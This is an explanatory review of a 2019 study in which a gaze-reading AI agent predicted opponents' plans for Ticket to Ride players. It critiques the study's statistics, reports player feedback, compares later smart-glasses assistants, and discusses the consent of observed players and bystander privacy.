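After settling the wording, the Melbourne group tried the agent in live games. *Designing Interactions with Intention-Aware Gaze-Enabled Artificial Agents* (Newn, Singh and colleagues, 2019) describes how 30 players used the agent's help against a human opponent. The group hoped the agent would improve players' situation awareness with less mental effort than a gaze display requires.

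### Three rounds with three kinds of help

The researchers recruited 60 people for 30 pairs, each with an assisted player and an observed player. The two sat in separate rooms and played three rounds of Ticket to Ride against each other. The assisted player received a different kind of help in each round, and the researchers varied the order between pairs so that practice would not favour any one kind.

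| Kind of help | What the assisted player received | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze display | A live heatmap of the opponent's gaze | Throughout the round |
| Detailed predictions | The opponent's predicted plan, with an explanation | Every two minutes |
| Short predictions | The predicted plan only | Every minute |

The agent made the predictions but did not yet write its own messages. A hidden researcher in a control room looked at a graph of the opponent's ten most likely plans and followed fixed rules to turn it into a sentence. Routes that appeared in more of the plans had thicker lines on the graph. The assisted players knew the predictions came from an AI that used their opponent's gaze and moves.

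Each player had to keep all three tickets dealt at the start of a round, so the agent had up to six destination cities to work out. Players had 12 minutes in total for their turns and thought aloud as they played. From time to time, the assisted player had to rate the current information on a slider that appeared on their screen and explain the rating.

After each round, the assisted players filled in the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire with six scales, including mental demand, effort and frustration. They also rated the round from 1 to 7 on questions such as how well they could discern the opponent's intentions and how distracting the help was. At the end, they ranked the three kinds of help by preference, demand and usefulness, and the researchers interviewed them. An eye tracker on the assisted player's own screen recorded two possible signs of mental effort: how often the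 pupil's diameter oscillated, and fixations longer than 500 milliseconds, which can indicate deeper processing.

The assisted players never played a round without help. Newn and colleagues describe the observed players, who had no help, as the control group, but these were different people, and their opponents had information about them. The study can therefore compare ways of presenting an opponent's intentions, but it cannot show whether players do better with the agent than without help.

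### Ratings, rankings and eye movements

Newn and colleagues found no significant differences between the three kinds of help in the questionnaire ratings. Players tended to find the help less distracting when it contained less information, but this difference wasn't significant either. Players' median ratings were 6 out of 7 for how well they understood the predictions and 5 for how reliable the predictions were. The researchers conclude that the messages were clear but the agent did not meet players' expectations, perhaps because some predictions were wrong, obvious or too late to act on. They don't report how often the agent was right in these games, so it is hard to say which of these problems mattered most.

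Players ranked the gaze display as the most demanding kind of help, but also as the most useful and the one they liked best. Their average workload on the NASA-TLX was also higher with the gaze display than with the agent. None of these differences was significant. Newn and colleagues write that the agent had no effect on players' performance, but they don't give scores or numbers of wins.

The only significant result came from the eye tracker, which showed that players' long fixations lasted longer with detailed predictions than with the gaze display or short predictions. Newn and colleagues suggest that players needed time to process the longer messages. The pupil measure did not differ significantly, so there is little sign that the detailed predictions made the round as a whole more demanding.

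The paper names the Mann-Whitney test for this result, which compares two separate groups of people, but the reported values (W = 0, Z = 4.78) are exactly what a Wilcoxon signed-rank test would give for 30 people who all differed in the same direction. The Wilcoxon test compares each person's own measurements under two conditions. It ranks the 30 differences by size and adds up the ranks of those that go against the trend, so W is 0 only if no differences do. If the values are right, every player had longer fixations with the detailed predictions than with each of the other two kinds of help, which is remarkably uniform for such a noisy measure.

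The null results have a similar problem, so some modest differences in the ratings may have gone undetected. The researchers analysed the questionnaire ratings and the NASA-TLX with the Kruskal-Wallis test, which is also meant for separate groups, although the same 30 people took part in all three rounds. This matters because some people give high ratings to everything and others give low ones. Suppose 15 players rated the gaze display one point more distracting than the short predictions, and the other 15 rated the two the same. A test that compared each player with themselves would detect a clear difference, since chance would rarely produce 15 differences in one direction and none in the other. A test for separate groups could easily miss it if the ratings were widely spread. For the final rankings, the researchers did use a suitable test, Friedman's.

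### What players liked and disliked

The interviews help explain why neither form of help came out ahead. Sixteen of the 30 assisted players found the gaze display informative, and ten called it distracting. One said it moved too much, and another said it made their turns longer. Three found it demanding to think about their own plans and the opponent's at the same time, a difficulty that players also had in the 2018 study.

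But unlike the messages, the gaze display showed directly which part of the map the opponent was interested in, was always available, and could be ignored when players were busy. One player preferred it because there were no pop-ups to read. The same player liked knowing the general area the opponent was aiming for, but did not feel experienced enough to use this information well.

Ten players said they had to spend time deciphering the agent's predictions, mostly because they did not know the map. Thirteen of the assisted players had never played the game. A player who read that the opponent was building from Washington to New Orleans had to find both cities and imagine the path between them, even with hints about regions, such as "in the South East".

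Players who liked the predictions often mentioned details of time and place, such as how long the opponent had been looking at an area. They also liked the agent to hedge or mention alternative paths. One player found predictions of the opponent's longer routes more useful for planning than those of shorter routes, which suggests that distal intentions are worth reporting even when the next move is uncertain. In general, players preferred short predictions to detailed ones because they were quicker to read and use.

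Players complained mainly that the agent's pop-ups interrupted them and broke their concentration. Having to reflect on each prediction and rate it distracted them further from the game. An ordinary assistant would not need these ratings, so the study probably made the agent seem more intrusive than it had to be.

Players also found the predictions less useful as a round went on, because the opponent's claimed routes already revealed the plan. The agent did not tell them when an earlier prediction no longer held. One player wondered whether the opponent had run short of cards or a block had worked. Others noticed that the agent could not predict blocking, because its planner has no goal for it. Some were annoyed that it kept reporting plans that did not affect their own.

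### Was the agent a success?

Newn and colleagues call the study a "positive account" of people interacting with such an agent. Part of that description is well supported. The agent made its predictions during live games, whereas the group had previously tested the program only on recordings. Players understood the messages, and some used the early ones to plan.

The claim that the agent provides awareness without the distraction of a gaze display has weaker support. Ratings for distraction and workload favoured the agent, while rankings for preference and usefulness favoured the gaze display, but none of these differences was significant. A study of 30 people could miss a real difference, so finding no significant one doesn't show that the agent was as informative as the display, although the researchers suggest it does. In their discussion, which is more cautious than the abstract, they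 say they only partially achieved their goals.

The study also provides little evidence on whether explanations help. The detailed predictions were longer than the short ones, came half as often and included an explanation, so players who preferred the short predictions may have liked the brevity, the more frequent updates or the absence of an explanation. Newn and colleagues chose the intervals to imitate the quick and the more considered ways of writing messages in the earlier study. A clearer test would send the same predictions at the same times, with and without explanations. It could also let players open an explanation only when they doubted a prediction.

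### Showing less, at better moments

Newn and colleagues suggest marking the predicted route on the map and adding a short note, as one of the players had proposed. Players could still see at a glance where the opponent is going, which is the main advantage of the gaze display, but without a constantly moving patch of colour.

Text can work well for some kinds of help. In *Pro²Assist* (2026), 20 people tried an assistant on augmented-reality glasses that guides the wearer through practical tasks, and 60% preferred its help as text on the display. The next step of a task is easy to put in a sentence, whereas a path across a map is easier to draw. *VisionClaw* (2026), which describes an AI agent on smart glasses, also favours visual cues, placed at the edge of the wearer's view, on the grounds that continuous audio notifications take up too much attention. However, that agent acts only when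 the wearer asks, so its users did not test such cues for unprompted help.

Timing is just as important. The Melbourne agent sent its messages on a fixed schedule. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) cites interviews with 24 software developers, who strongly preferred help that could detect their mental state to help at fixed intervals.

The assistant in *From Gaze to Guidance* (Danry, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tracks a reader's gaze through a pair of glasses and uses a language model to infer which words or passages caused difficulty. In early trials it interrupted people while they were reading, which frustrated them even when its inference was correct, so the researchers made it wait until the reader had finished the passage. An agent helping a Ticket to Ride player might similarly wait for the opponent's turn.

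Danry and colleagues then compared this assistant with one that could use only the text. Each of the 36 participants used both. They answered 96.3% of the recall questions correctly with the gaze-aware assistant and 88.9% with the other, and they needed an average of 57 words to get help, compared with 83. Their scores for defining terms and understanding concepts did not improve significantly, and neither did their workload on the NASA-TLX. Gaze seems to have helped the assistant choose what to talk about without making the task feel much easier. The comparison with Ticket to Ride is limited because these readers received help based on their own gaze and had no opponent to think about.

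Newn and colleagues suggest that the agent should take account of what the assisted player already knows by keeping track of its earlier messages and, ideally, inferring the player's plans as well as the opponent's. It could then message the player only when the opponent's plan threatens a route the player wants, which would deal with the complaint about irrelevant predictions. It could also tell the player when a plan it had reported was no longer likely.

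The agent could probably infer the assisted player's plans from their gaze, as it does for the opponent. Judging what the player knows from their gaze would be riskier. Five of the readers in Danry and colleagues' study reported that the assistant had misread them, for example by taking rereading as a sign of confusion. One said they reread the parts they understood best. Likewise, a player who keeps looking at a route may not have noticed the opponent's interest in it, or may already be planning a response.

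The agent could ask players what they intend, but *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that frequent requests for confirmation can interrupt the task. It recommends letting people change how much initiative an assistant takes during an activity, since they may want detailed guidance while learning and only occasional reminders later. It also warns designers against treating every dismissed suggestion as a permanent preference. Newn and colleagues similarly want the agent to adjust its level of detail. In their game, a newcomer might want the region and the path marked on the map, while an experienced player might need only the name of a city.

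### A demonstration game and smart glasses

Newn and Singh worked together on two shorter follow-ups in 2019. One of them, *Combining Implicit Gaze and AI for Real-Time Intention Projection* (Newn, Singh and colleagues, 2019), presents a path-planning game in which the agent uses players' gaze to project their future plans. The game was a playful demonstration of the agent, not a further test of whether the agent helps people.

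The other follow-up moves the agent from a desktop screen to a pair of glasses. In *AI-mediated gaze-based intention recognition for smart eyewear*, Newn, Tag and colleagues (2019) argue that commercial smart glasses did little that other wearable devices could not, and that an agent able to recognise intentions would give them a distinct use. The glasses would track the wearer's gaze during ordinary activities, and the agent would offer personalised help to that same wearer without being asked.

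A kitchen or a street would be a much harder setting for the Melbourne model because it has no fixed map and no complete list of possible goals. In later work on rehabilitation robots, Crocher and colleagues, including Singh and Newn, say that clinics had not yet adopted gaze-based methods because head-mounted eye trackers have practical drawbacks and the algorithms generalise only to a limited extent.

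Newn and colleagues also describe a possible use in factories. In an earlier system by other researchers, robots and people shared a work area divided into cells, and a robot had to stop whenever a person entered a shared cell. If the robot could infer from someone's gaze that they were heading for a bench in a different cell, it could keep working. The group suggests air traffic control and wargaming as other uses, and hopes to let users ask the agent "what-if" questions about another person's likely actions.

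### The player who did not know

The observed players in the 30-pair study had agreed to eye tracking but did not know that it would help their opponent. Their gaze was the basis for all three kinds of help. The researchers told both players that they were recording physiological signals for later analysis, and assured the assisted players that the opponent would not receive any information about them. The university's ethics committee approved the study, which the researchers describe as involving mild deception.

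The paper reports no findings on how the observed players felt about this, so the "positive account" covers only the players who benefited. The observed players filled in questionnaires about workload and their experience of the game, but mainly to pass the time while the assisted players completed longer ones.

Later surveys suggest the observed players might have objected. In *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios*, Bozkir, Bühler and colleagues (2025) asked 525 people in the United States and 525 in Germany about imagined augmented-reality apps that infer personal attributes from eye movements. People were more comfortable if the app benefited them and less comfortable if other people could see their data. In Ticket to Ride, the observed player gains nothing, and a rival uses the information against them. But the stakes in a board game are low, and the survey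 covered more sensitive matters, such as stress, identity and sexual preference.

The same worry can arise outside competition. In *REFLECTing SPERET* (2025), a study of ethics in eye-tracking research, one respondent was working on a learning environment that used gaze to assess students. The respondent feared that teachers would discover things they normally could not, and thought that only the student concerned should be able to watch the recording.

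People who gain from a device may also be poor judges of what others will accept. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed 232 current or potential wearers of camera glasses in China and 293 potential bystanders. The bystanders' desire to be asked for consent before recording was stronger than the wearers' willingness to ask. Depending on the setting, 65% to 90% of bystanders said they would take some defensive action, most often avoiding the camera. The survey was about video, but the players in 2018 who hid or faked their gaze once they knew about the heatmap defended themselves in much the same way.

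Asking for consent could therefore make the agent less accurate. In a competitive game, an opponent who knows about the eye tracker has good reason to mislead it, and the tests with deceptive gaze gave mixed results. A factory worker who shares a space with a robot would usually want it to predict where they are going, so asking for consent there might reduce accuracy only slightly.
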